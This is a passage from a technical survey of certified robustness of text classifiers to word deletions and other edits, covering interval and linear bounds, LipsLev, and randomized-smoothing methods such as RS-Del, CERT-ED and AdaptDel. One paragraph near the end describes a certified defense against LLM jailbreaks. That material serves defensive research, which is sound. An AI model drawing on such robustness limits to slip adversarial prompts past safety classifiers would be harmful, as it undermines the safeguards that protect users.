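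Training a model on one kind of damage may not protect it against another. Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit can carry over, but Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) found that it often doesn't, in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used entropy regularisation on SQuAD, where the highest possible entropy was 11.9. Before this training, BERT's entropy on inputs with all function words deleted was 3.4. Training on that deletion raised it to the maximum, but training on examples without a question raised it only to 3.7.

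Contrary to Shinoda and colleagues' hopes, networks trained this way did no better on questions from other sources, and some did much worse. After RoBERTa was trained to have low confidence on questions altered by two kinds of deletion and two kinds of reordering, its F1 score on questions from the Natural Questions dataset fell from 61.8% to 25.3%, although its score on ordinary SQuAD questions was unchanged. In the earlier experiments with swapped names, training on altered questions helped when the test data differed from the training data. Those altered questions were mostly grammatical, which may explain the difference.

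A network can also learn the wrong behaviour from such training. In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) trained networks to answer "unknown" when the passage that answers a question had been deleted from the story. Before this training, the large version of RoBERTa still gave the original answer in 55.7% of these cases. Afterwards it did so in 5.0%, while its F1 score on the full stories fell by less than a point.

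These networks pick most of their answers from the story, so the researchers put the deleted answer back as a stray word at the end. One shortened story read "Alan works in an office. park." A network could therefore learn to answer "unknown" whenever a story ends with a stray word.

To check for this, Chaturvedi and colleagues had a language model write a full sentence containing the answer and added that instead of the loose words. RoBERTa still gave the original answer in only 5.7% of cases. The large version of BERT gave it in 32.9%, down from 46.3% before the training. With the loose words, its rate had fallen from 57.8% to 5.1%, so most of BERT's apparent improvement depended on them.

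## Carrying deletion bounds to other networks

Welbl and colleagues proved their deletion bounds for one small network that ignores word order. They saw this network as a step towards larger attention-based networks such as BERT, and expected that similar bounds could pass through BERT's attention layers. They named two obstacles, BERT's depth and the way it splits words into pieces.

### Depth, word pieces and length

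Depth is a problem because interval bounds usually loosen from layer to layer, and the standard version of BERT has twelve blocks of several layers each.

Word pieces complicate these proofs because a token may be only part of a word. Suppose BERT splits "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". Deleting the word removes all three tokens. A proof over all token deletions would cover this case, but it would also cover texts that lack only "un", which no word deletion produces. The model might rightly become more confident when "un" disappears, and the proof would then fail on a text it didn't need to cover. The verifier therefore has to track which tokens belong to the same word. Single-letter deletions are even harder to certify, since one missing letter can change how the rest of the word splits.

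A more general obstacle is that interval methods normally start from a box with a fixed number of dimensions. If each word is represented by 200 numbers, a 14-word text has 2,800, but only 2,600 after one deletion. Deleting a word also shifts the words after it. In "The film was not good", the third place holds "was", but after some deletions it holds "not", "good" or nothing. A box for the third place would have to contain all of these. BERT also adds a position vector to each word's vector, so deleting a word changes the input for every word after it.

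### Starting from substitutions

Word substitutions leave every other word in its place, so they avoid the length problem, which is why verification of text models began with them. In the two 2019 studies that applied IBP to text, Huang and colleagues verified convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all along a text, and Jia and colleagues verified both these and LSTMs, which read a text word by word. Both groups proved the same-label property, using a separate box at each position to enclose the original word and its allowed replacements.

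### Linear bounds for transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification method for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's large language models. The method bounds each value by linear functions of the input instead of fixed lower and upper limits, which preserves some of the relations between values that intervals lose. In the earlier example where IBP doubled the true range of *h*₁ − *h*₂, linear bounds would give the exact range.

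Self-attention makes this harder because it multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. Shi and colleagues enclose each product between two linear functions. If *x* lies between *l*ₓ and *u*ₓ, and *y* between *l*ᵧ and *u*ᵧ, then

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

For *x* between 1 and 2 and *y* between 1 and 3, the lower function is *x* + *y* − 1. It is exact when *x* and *y* are both 1, but when *x* is 2 and *y* is 3 it gives 4, while the true product is 6. Every product bounded this way adds some slack.

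The edits in this work move one or two word vectors slightly, and the property to be proved is again that the label stays the same. The table shows how far one word's vector can move in any direction before the proof fails, averaged over ten Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, so the true limit can't be higher than that.

| Layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
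|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The second layer reduced the distance that IBP could certify by a factor of about 1,400, and the third reduced it by a further factor of 300. Linear bounds lost much less, but with three layers they reached only 7% of the upper limit, and 29% on a second dataset of film reviews.

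Shi and colleagues trained these small transformers from scratch and simplified their normalisation step to keep the bounds tight. They left out BERT because no method of the time could verify it tightly. They also did not attempt deletions, and their proofs assume that every input word keeps its position.

### Deletions in networks that read word by word

An LSTM can process text of any length because it keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each word. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) uses this state to certify robustness to deletions together with other edits.

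Their method, ARC, builds up boxes of possible states as it moves through the text. Let *H*<sub>*j*,*d*</sub> be a box that contains every state the network can reach after the first *j* words of the original, with exactly *d* of them deleted. If the rules allow the deletion of word *x*<sub>*j*</sub>, then

$$H_{j,d} = \text{LSTM}(x_j,\, H_{j-1,d}) \;\sqcup\; H_{j-1,d-1}$$

The first term covers the texts that keep the word, where the network reads it and updates its state. The second covers the texts that drop it, where the state stays the same. The symbol ⊔ stands for the smallest box that contains both.

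Suppose a text begins "to the movie" and one of its first two words is deleted. Before reaching "movie", the network has read either "to" or "the". ARC puts both states in one box and processes "movie" once for both. For up to two deletions it needs three boxes per word, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. However, a box can include many values that neither text produces. For example, joining the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 12 gives 1 to 12.

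Zhang and colleagues allowed the deletion of up to two stop words, such as "the" and "of". They combined this with up to two synonym replacements or up to two duplicated words. The property was again that the label stays correct, which is reasonable here because stop words seldom decide whether a film review is positive. The results for an LSTM on such reviews were:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Deletions and synonyms, proved (%) | Deletions and synonyms, true (%) | Deletions and duplicates, proved (%) | Deletions and duplicates, true (%) |
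|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.9 | 1.2 | 65.2 |
| Adversarial | 84.0–84.4 | 4.3 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 68.7 |
| Against ARC's bounds | 82.5–82.6 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The "true" columns come from trying every allowed edit. As with the no-increase property, adversarial training made the property true more often without making it provable. Here, however, training against the bounds made the property true most often and provable most often, and it lowered accuracy by only about two points. The results were weaker for a Tree-LSTM, which combines words along the grammatical structure of the sentence. On a harder task with five classes, the Tree-LSTM was 46% accurate, and ARC certified 31% of the sentences for deletions and synonyms and 19% for deletions and duplicates.

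ARC's last box bounds the class scores, so it could also give an upper bound on a probability and be used to test the no-increase property. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. Allowing any number of deletions of any words would require many more boxes, each containing the states of very different texts, so the bounds would probably be loose.

### A certified radius from one run

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) present LipsLev, a method that uses a Lipschitz constant instead of boxes. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Here the input change is measured by Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, counted in characters.

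Let *g*(*x*) be the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. If one edit can change the margin by at most *G*, then

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le G \cdot \text{dist}(x, x'), \qquad \text{certified radius} = \left\lfloor \frac{g(x)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets on the right mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.6 and a *G* of 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6, so the label can't change, but three edits might change it. With several classes, the smallest radius applies. *G* depends mainly on the network's weights, so certifying a text takes only one ordinary run to get the margin.

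To find *G*, Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound how much each layer can magnify a difference and multiply the bounds. Because the sequences of vectors they compare may have different lengths, they use the ERP distance, which aligns two sequences to minimise their total difference and can insert gaps that count as zeros in either one. Compared place by place, the sequences (3, 1, 4) and (3, 4) differ by 3 in the second place and 4 in the third, or 7 in total. With a gap opposite the 1, they differ by only 1.

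The network is convolutional because a convolution copes well with shifted text. Its filter computes the same weighted sum for every window of, say, ten consecutive characters. A deletion changes only the windows around it. The windows further along move but keep their values, and the network then adds up all the windows, so their positions don't matter. For one convolutional layer, the formula is

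$$G = \lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E)$$

The first factor is the size of the difference between the two classes' final weights. *M*(*K*) is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights over all positions in the window. *M*(*E*) is the largest size of any character vector or any difference between two character vectors.

### A gap in the proof

This formula holds for substitutions, but its proof has a gap for insertions and deletions. The proof aligns the two texts separately for each position in the filter's window, but it needs a single alignment that works for all positions.

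A counterexample shows that this matters. The text is "ababab…", 40 letters long, and the vectors for "a" and "b" are the single numbers 0.5 and −0.5. A filter ten letters wide has weights 1, −1, 1, −1, …, and the margin is the sum of its outputs after ReLU. Then *M*(*K*) is 10 and the other two factors are 1, so one edit should change the margin by at most 10.

Ten windows contain any given letter in the middle of the text. Five of them match the filter and give 5 each. The other five give −5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the ten windows contribute 25. After that letter is deleted, nine windows span the gap, and together they contribute 10. All other windows keep their values, so the single deletion lowers the margin by 15.

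Trained networks may never come close to this worst case. But a valid constant for deletions would have to be larger for wide filters, which would shrink the certified radii. The results below depend on the published formula, and the networks for three of the four datasets used filters ten characters wide.

### What the method achieved, and at what cost

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with an exhaustive search of all single edits and with a version of IBP. They trained each network with three ways of measuring vector size. The table uses the measure that gave LipsLev its best result at distance 1.

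| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Exhaustive, 1 edit (%) | IBP, 1 edit (%) | LipsLev, 1 edit (%) | LipsLev, 2 edits (%) | Exhaustive, seconds per text | LipsLev, seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 | 29.12 | 0.0097 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 | 2.31 | 0.0022 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 | 978.94 | 0.014 |
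| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 | 130.49 | 0.0047 |

LipsLev was about 1,000 to 70,000 times faster than exhaustive search, which had to try up to 85,686 versions of an AG-News text for a single edit and could not finish for two. At one edit, LipsLev never certified a larger share of texts than exhaustive search confirmed. This makes the gap in the proof less worrying, but comparing totals can't establish that every certificate was right.

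The Fake-News results stand out but come from only 50 texts. The articles are long, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues found on two other datasets that longer texts are easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them. On 1,000 Fake-News texts, the same type of network still had a verified accuracy of 75.97% at two edits and 4.27% at ten.

LipsLev is fast, but the training it requires makes models much less accurate. To keep *G* at 1 or below, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training. This reduced accuracy on SST-2 validation data from 86–89% to 63–67%, while always choosing the more common class gives about 56%. Without the constraint, LipsLev could certify nothing. Adding more convolutional layers lowered both ordinary and verified accuracy, so depth is an obstacle for this method too.

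A radius of one or two characters also covers very few whole-word deletions, because even deleting "not" and the space next to it takes four edits.

LipsLev can certify the same-label property but not the no-increase property, which allows no rise in confidence. A Lipschitz constant limits changes in both directions, so even a perfect constant leaves room for a small rise unless the output never changes.

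### When intervals can handle deletions

IBP needs an input of fixed length if its box surrounds the text itself, but the box can also start later in the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that this requirement prevents IBP from verifying edit distance, yet their own IBP baseline starts the box later. It runs the first layers on every version of the text with one edit, then draws a box around the summed vectors, which have the same size for every text. The bounds are valid, but computing them takes slightly longer than exhaustive search. ARC similarly puts its boxes around the LSTM's state. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list ARC among the methods limited to replacements, although their introduction acknowledges that earlier methods can handle the removal of stop words.

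They don't cite Welbl and colleagues, who computed bounds covering every possible deletion without running the network on each version. This was possible because the decomposable attention model ignores word order and transforms each word separately, its attention weights always add up to 1, and its final sums contain only positive terms.

BERT's attention weights also add up to 1, so one could bound the averages in its first attention layer for every deletion at once. But that layer mixes each word with all the others, so its outputs depend on which words are missing. The second layer would therefore have to average intervals instead of known vectors, and the intervals would widen again at every later layer.

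Measurements by Shi and colleagues suggest that this would be a serious problem. In their one-layer transformer, the distance to the nearest label-changing word was over 3,000 times the largest movement that IBP could certify for a single word. A box covering all the words in a sentence would be far too wide for IBP in such a network, even with only one layer. Special training might help, as it did for the LSTM, but the networks in this experiment had only ordinary training.

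### No proof yet for a transformer

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a proof of the no-increase property for a transformer or a language model. Recent work has addressed some of the obstacles separately.

Ordinary transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, which is one reason LipsLev doesn't extend to them. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) introduces a transformer that has one. It treats the context as a probability distribution over tokens and measures how far that distribution moves. Deleting one of many tokens moves it only slightly, so a guarantee for deletions seems possible in principle. But it would be a same-label guarantee, for the same reason as LipsLev's. The method would not solve the tokeniser problem either, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues also list as a challenge. They add that transformers without a tokeniser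 do poorly on character-level tasks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial from October, still describes LipsLev as a first step towards bringing such methods to language.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that a transformer's output meets a given condition. Each calculation covers only one input, so covering all the deletions from a text would require a separate calculation for each shortened version.

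Two other papers concern transformers that ignore part of their input. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) bounds attention weights to prove that certain designed inputs overwhelm a transformer, so that the remaining tokens no longer affect its output. This proves a form of under-sensitivity, whereas a safety certificate would have to rule it out. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) assumes, for some of its results, that a transformer can't distinguish two inputs if deleting or duplicating a small share of the tokens turns one into the other. Such a transformer would satisfy the no-increase property for small deletions, but only because it could not respond to them, even if the missing word were a "not" in a long text.

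## Certificates from random deletion

Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the majority class. One can prove a limit on how fast that majority changes as the input changes. The method uses only the network's answers, so it also works for transformers, whereas interval and Lipschitz bounds depend on a network's weights and layers and need new mathematics for each new type of network. Its drawbacks are that the certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the network itself, and holds with high probability instead of certainty.

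### A vote over shortened copies

In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues alter the input by deletion alone:

1. Copy the text and delete each word with probability *p*, independently of the others.
2. Run the classifier on the remaining words and record the class.
3. Repeat this many times and take the most frequent class as the prediction.
4. Make a new set of copies and count how many receive that class. From this count, calculate a lower bound on *μ*, the share of all possible copies that receive it.
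5. Convert the bound into a certified radius.

Step 4 needs new copies because the class that won the first count may have won partly by luck. If 4,000 new copies all receive the predicted class, *μ* is at least 99.93% with 95% confidence. The certificate has the same confidence level, so the procedure overstates the radius for a given text at most 5% of the time.

The deletion probability is usually high. At 90%, a 15-word text keeps one or two words on average. An ordinary classifier does badly on such fragments, so Huang and colleagues train theirs on inputs with words randomly deleted, each with the label of the full input.

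### How far a deletion can move the vote

Suppose someone deletes *n* words from a text *x*, which leaves *x′*. When RS-Del makes copies of *x*, it happens to delete the same *n* words with probability *pⁿ*. It treats the other words exactly as it would in *x′*, so these copies have the same distribution as copies of *x′*. Therefore

$$\mu(x) = p^n \mu(x') + (1 - p^n)\, q$$

where *q* is the share of the predicted class among the copies that keep at least one of the *n* words. Its value is unknown, but it lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible share for *x′*, and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

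$$1 - \frac{1 - \mu(x)}{p^n} \;\le\; \mu(x') \;\le\; \frac{\mu(x)}{p^n}$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.95, the share is still at least 85.7% after 10 deletions and at least 54.3% after 21. After 22, the lower bound is 49.2%, which no longer guarantees a majority, so the certified radius for deletions is 21 words.

### Insertions and substitutions

Random deletion also gives guarantees against other edits, because it often reduces similar texts to the same words. If someone inserts *m* words, a random copy of the new text loses all of them with probability *pᵐ*, and is then a random copy of the original. The other copies might all receive a different class, so the original class keeps a share of at least *pᵐμ*. If someone replaces *s* words, deleting the same positions from both texts removes all the affected words with probability *pˢ*, so the share can fall by at most 1 − *pˢ*.

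To get a radius, one finds the largest number of edits that keeps the share at or above a threshold *ν*. The example again uses *p* = 0.9, *μ* = 0.95 and *ν* = 0.5:

| Change to the text | Certified radius, before rounding down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | log((1 − *μ*)/(1 − *ν*)) / log *p* | 21 |
| Insertions only | log(*ν*/*μ*) / log *p* | 6 |
| Any edits | log(1 + *ν* − *μ*) / log *p* | 5 |

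Substitutions are the worst case, so the last row covers any mixture of edits.

The radius in that row also can't exceed log 0.5 / log *p*, even if every copy receives the same class. This limit is 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90%, 13 at 95% and 138 at 99.5%. The formula for deletions has no such limit, although sampling limits the radius in practice. At a rate of 90%, 4,000 copies that all receive the same class give a radius of 61 deletions.

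### Counting edits backwards

Huang and colleagues' table lists the formula for 21 deletions in the row for insertions, because they count edits from the neighbouring text back to the certified text. If the neighbour lacks three words, three words must be inserted to recover the certified text.

This suits a defender who receives a text that an attacker may already have changed, and who wants to know whether the original would have been given the same label. If the attacker only inserted words, deleting those words from the received text gives back the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states the general rule that a defence against insertions has to cover deletions from the received text, and vice versa.

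Someone who has the complete text and wants to know how deletions would affect its label can use the radius of 21. If they instead suspect that the text they received is already missing words, they have to use the radius of 6, because the complete text is longer.

### A label that survives the loss of every word

Under these formulas, some certificates cover deletion of the whole text. With the values above, a 15-word text has a certified radius of 21 deletions, so its label provably stays the same when no words are left.

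One can check this without the formula. Random deletion empties a 15-word text with probability 0.9¹⁵, or 20.6%. If the classifier gave the empty text a different class, *μ* could be at most 79.4%, so a share of 95% requires the empty text to receive the same class. 55% of the copies have at most one word left, so the classifier must give most of those the same class too.

If one applied this to the premises of SNLI, which average about 14 words, and left the hypotheses intact, a certificate with these values would prove that deleting any of the premise words, or even all of them, leaves the label unchanged. No same-label guarantee could be stronger. But for a pair labelled entailment or contradiction, it would also prove that the smoothed classifier doesn't need the premise, an extreme form of under-sensitivity.

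The empty text has only one label, so certificates this strong are possible for only one class. At a deletion rate of 90%, *μ* is at most 79.4% for a 15-word text of any other class, which limits the radius to 8 deletions or 3 edits of any kind. Long documents almost never lose all their words at this rate, so the limit doesn't matter for them.

### Why these bounds can't prove the no-increase property

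Proving the no-increase property requires an upper bound on *μ*(*x′*) no higher than *μ*(*x*). The upper bound here is *μ*/*pⁿ*. Since *pⁿ* is below 1, this bound is higher than *μ* and can't rule out a rise. With *μ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, it already exceeds 100% after one deletion. The only exception is a share of exactly 100%, which can't rise, but sampling can never establish that a share is exactly 100%.

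The bound can't be tightened using the same information, because some classifiers reach it. Suppose a classifier answers "negative" if a text contains "not" and "positive" otherwise. At a deletion rate of 90%, "not" is missing from 90% of the copies of "The film was not good", so "positive" gets 90% of the votes. If someone deletes "not" from the original sentence, that share rises to 100%, which is exactly *μ*/*p*. Proving the no-increase property therefore requires more information about the classifier than its share of votes. Averaging the classifier's confidence over the copies instead of counting votes doesn't help, because the same algebra applies.

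In the example, the classifier labels the full sentence correctly, but the majority vote used in smoothing gets it wrong. At a deletion rate of 90%, changing a single word can move a label's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the word means. The certificate depends on this limit, so the protection against harmful edits comes from making the vote less sensitive to each word.

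### Malware

RS-Del suits malware detection better, because program files are very long and an attacker's edits leave the correct label unchanged. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, Huang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that the smoothed detector classified 91% of the test files correctly and provably kept its answer under any 128 edits. Checking all these edits by brute force would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs per file, whereas RS-Del needs a few thousand.

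Smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. On a second dataset, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy more, from 98.9% to 86.9%.

Huang and colleagues also favoured the malicious class, where guarantees matter most, by moving the decision threshold. The median radius for malicious files then reached as much as 582 bytes, compared with 137 bytes for all files before the change, with the same accuracy.

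### Certificates for ordinary text

*CERT-ED* applies random deletion to whole words, with RoBERTa as the underlying classifier. It also improves the radius when there are more than two classes. RS-Del requires the winning class to keep at least half the votes, even if the others are split among many classes. CERT-ED compares the winner's share *μ* with an upper bound *μ′* on the runner-up's share:

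$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu' - \mu}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose *p* is 0.9, the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%. RS-Del can't certify anything, but CERT-ED certifies one edit of any kind.

The table shows how the deletion rate affects accuracy and the median certified radius, in words, for news topics (AG-News), film reviews (IMDB) and spam detection (SpamAssassin). The radii cover any kind of edit. The last column is the ceiling from the formula.

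| Deletion rate | AG-News, accuracy (%) | Radius | IMDB, accuracy (%) | Radius | SpamAssassin, accuracy (%) | Radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84 | – | 93.47 | – | 98.02 | – | – |
| 80% | 93.33 | 2 | 89.60 | 1 | 97.81 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.72 | 3 | 88.26 | 2 | 97.81 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 87.75 | 3 | 85.58 | 3 | 97.81 | 10 | 13 |
| 99% | 25.05 | 0 | 68.02 | 6 | 84.19 | 25 | 68 |

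CERT-ED plots certified accuracy as curves, and the median radius is one point on each curve. At a deletion rate of 90%, at least half of the emails have a certified radius of at least 6 words. Results were similar on two datasets of unreliable news, LUN and SatNews. On LUN, a deletion rate of 90% gave an accuracy of 98.28% and a median radius of 6 words. On SatNews, a rate of 95% gave an accuracy of 92.07% and a median radius of 8 words.

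For spam at deletion rates of 80% and 90%, the median radius equals the ceiling, so only a higher deletion rate could increase it. At 99%, an average email keeps about two of its 228 words in each copy, yet the combined vote is still right for 84% of emails. This is plausible because the copies together contain practically every word of the email, although each copy's vote can depend only on how a few words fit together.

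Film reviews lose more accuracy, which the researchers suggest is because sentiment is more sensitive to single words such as "not", whereas the evidence for fake news is usually spread over the whole text. If so, the datasets with the largest certified radii are also those where a large radius is least likely to force a wrong label.

Accuracy on AG-News collapses at 99% deletion because most of the copies are empty. The texts average 38 words, and at that length about 68% of a text's copies have no words left. All empty copies receive the same class, so that class is predicted for most texts. With four topics, this gives an accuracy of about 25%. The median radius of 0 probably means that misclassified texts count as zero.

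### Comparison with other smoothing methods

An earlier method, RanMASK, replaces random words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. Its certificates cover only substitutions, so they no longer hold if a single word is inserted. CERT-ED was more accurate on the four datasets with longer texts and about three times as fast on average, partly because its copies are shorter. RanMASK did slightly better on the short AG-News texts, where placeholders preserve the text's length and each word's position.

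The deletion guarantee in Text-CRS is much weaker than its name suggests, according to an analysis in *CERT-ED*. Text-CRS treats a deleted word as padding that moves to the end of the text. Deleting the first of ten words moves it nine places and each of the others one place, a total of 18, but Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most 10 for a text of that length. In general, deleting the first of *n* words causes a total movement of 2(*n* − 1), and the limit is *n*, so Text-CRS can't certify the deletion of an arbitrary word from any text longer than two words.

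CERT-ED also helped against actual attacks, including ones that made more edits than its certificates cover. An attack that swaps important words for synonyms lowered ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews to 8.0%, while CERT-ED's accuracy under the same attack was 54.0%. These attacks test for over-sensitivity, so they don't measure whether the smoothed classifier still responds to words that matter.

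### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

A fixed deletion rate treats short and long texts alike. A rate of 90% leaves a 20-word text with two words and a 1,000-word text with a hundred, which is probably more than the classifier needs. AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues published in November 2025, deletes a larger share of longer texts:

$$p(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

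|*x*| is the number of words in the text and *k* is roughly the number of words to keep. For film reviews with a minimum rate of 90%, *k* is 23. A review of average length, 231 words, has a deletion rate of 90%, while a review of 1,000 words has a rate of 97.7%. For substitutions, this raises the highest possible radius from 6 to about 29. Texts shorter than average stay at 90%, because a lower rate could reduce their certified radius to zero.

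Varying the deletion rate with text length makes the proof harder, because deleting words from a long text *x* gives a shorter text *x′* with a lower deletion rate. The copies of *x* that lose those words no longer have the same distribution as the copies of *x′*. A given fragment can be rare among the copies of one text and more common among the copies of the other.

In an invented example, a three-word text has a deletion rate of 80%. Someone deletes the third word, and the rate falls to 70%. The fragment with only the first two words makes up 3.2% of the copies of the original text, but 9% of the copies of the shorter one. If 95% of the original's copies receive the predicted class, up to 5% may receive another class. The two-word fragment could fall within that 5%, so the share of the shorter text's copies that receive the predicted class could be as low as 91%.

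Finding the worst case is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Each item is a fragment that takes up capacity equal to its share of the original's copies, and its value is its share of the new text's copies. The ratio of value to capacity rises or falls steadily with the number of words in the fragment, so one can fill the bag in order of fragment length without trying every combination. Huang and colleagues round the result in the safe direction, so the bound is valid but not always the tightest possible.

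This bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and how many words they have in common. So checking a radius of 10 means trying the 66 ways of dividing ten edits among deletions, insertions and substitutions, rather than every possible text. Calculating the radius takes less than 5% of the running time, and running the classifier takes nearly all the rest.

Huang and colleagues also tested AdaptDel+, a version that groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The results below use a deletion rate of 90% for CERT-ED and a minimum deletion rate of 90% for AdaptDel. The radius is the mean number of word edits, and misclassified texts count as zero.

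| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing (%) | CERT-ED, accuracy (%) | Radius | AdaptDel, accuracy (%) | Radius | AdaptDel+, accuracy (%) | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five classes) | 69.25 | 58.57 | 0.75 | 56.98 | 0.99 | 56.22 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.48 | 88.26 | 2.35 | 87.99 | 2.86 | 88.06 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02 | 97.81 | 5.03 | 97.73 | 6.25 | 96.93 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16 | 98.20 | 4.94 | 97.88 | 5.65 | 95.09 | 10.69 |

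AdaptDel increased the mean radius by 14–32% over CERT-ED and lowered accuracy by less than two points. AdaptDel+ more than doubled the radius on SpamAssassin and LUN. Much of that gain seems to come from deleting more words. AdaptDel with a minimum deletion rate of 95% reached mean radii of 11.58 on SpamAssassin and 9.64 on LUN, with slightly higher accuracy than AdaptDel+.

All three methods did poorly on the Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars. Smoothing lowered accuracy by more than ten points, and the median certificate covered no edits. The difference between four and five stars may depend on a few words, which random deletion removes from most copies.

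Huang and colleagues also report that their methods increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size takes only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million. Nearly all of the covered texts contain inserted or replaced words. Deleting exactly 6 words from a 228-word email gives at most about 10¹¹ different texts, while a typical CERT-ED certificate for such an email covers 10³⁸ or more.

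### Cheaper certificates

Smoothing is slow because it runs the model on thousands of copies of each text. CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies to predict a text's label and 4,000 to certify it, which takes 2.4 to 5.8 seconds per text on a data-centre graphics processor. For film reviews, AdaptDel+ reduces the time from 3.3 to 1.8 seconds because its copies are shorter.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single run of the classifier. ProxC, a simple version of their method, approves a prediction if the classifier's confidence on one randomly altered copy of the input exceeds a limit. They choose the limit using a separate set of unlabelled inputs, so that an attacker's change gets past this check for at most a chosen share of future inputs, such as 5%. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of photographs with 1,950 runs each, while ProxC approved 56.1% with one run each. In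 both cases, the majority vote that produces the label took another 50 runs. They also apply the method to text, using the bound from CERT-ED.

ProxC's guarantee holds on average over many inputs. It limits how often approvals are wrong but proves nothing about any particular text, so it is not a certificate in the sense used for the other methods.

### Deleting examples instead of words

The deletion argument works for any sequence, including a dataset. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study circuits, small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. They find a circuit by running the network on examples of that behaviour, but replacing a few examples can change which parts the search selects.

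Anani and colleagues delete examples at random, repeat the search many times, and keep only the parts that the search consistently selects or rejects. The radius formula is the same as for any edits to a text. If a part appears in more than 95% of the searches at a deletion rate of 90%, its place in the circuit is certified for up to five edits to the dataset. In GPT-2, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections, with the same or better accuracy. Insensitivity is desirable here because a circuit that depends on one or two examples probably doesn't explain the behaviour.

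### Large language models

Recent smoothing methods for large language models mostly certify edits other than deletion. *CertMoE* (2026) covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. It replaces random tokens with a placeholder, as RanMASK does, and counts how many positions have changed. Deleting one word shifts all the words after it, so it can count as many changes.

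*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) presents a defense against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. The defense keeps a random selection of *k* meaningful tokens from the prompt and classifies the result as safe or harmful. If an attacker has changed 3 of 50 meaningful tokens and the defense keeps 10, about half of the possible selections contain none of the changed tokens. Keeping fewer tokens makes a selection more likely to avoid the attacker's changes but makes the prompt harder to understand. The certified radius is again a number of changed tokens, not an edit distance.

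*CluCERT* (2025) removes tokens it classifies as irrelevant, then calculates the radius for the filtered text. What the certificate means for the original text is unclear, because deleting one word could change which other words the filter removes. The certificate also can't show whether the filter has removed a word that matters.

RS-Del needs only a model's answers, so in principle one could apply it to a large language model through an online service. With CERT-ED's settings, that would take 5,000 requests per text. The model would also have to classify fragments containing about a tenth of the original words, and CERT-ED's results depend on a classifier trained on such fragments.
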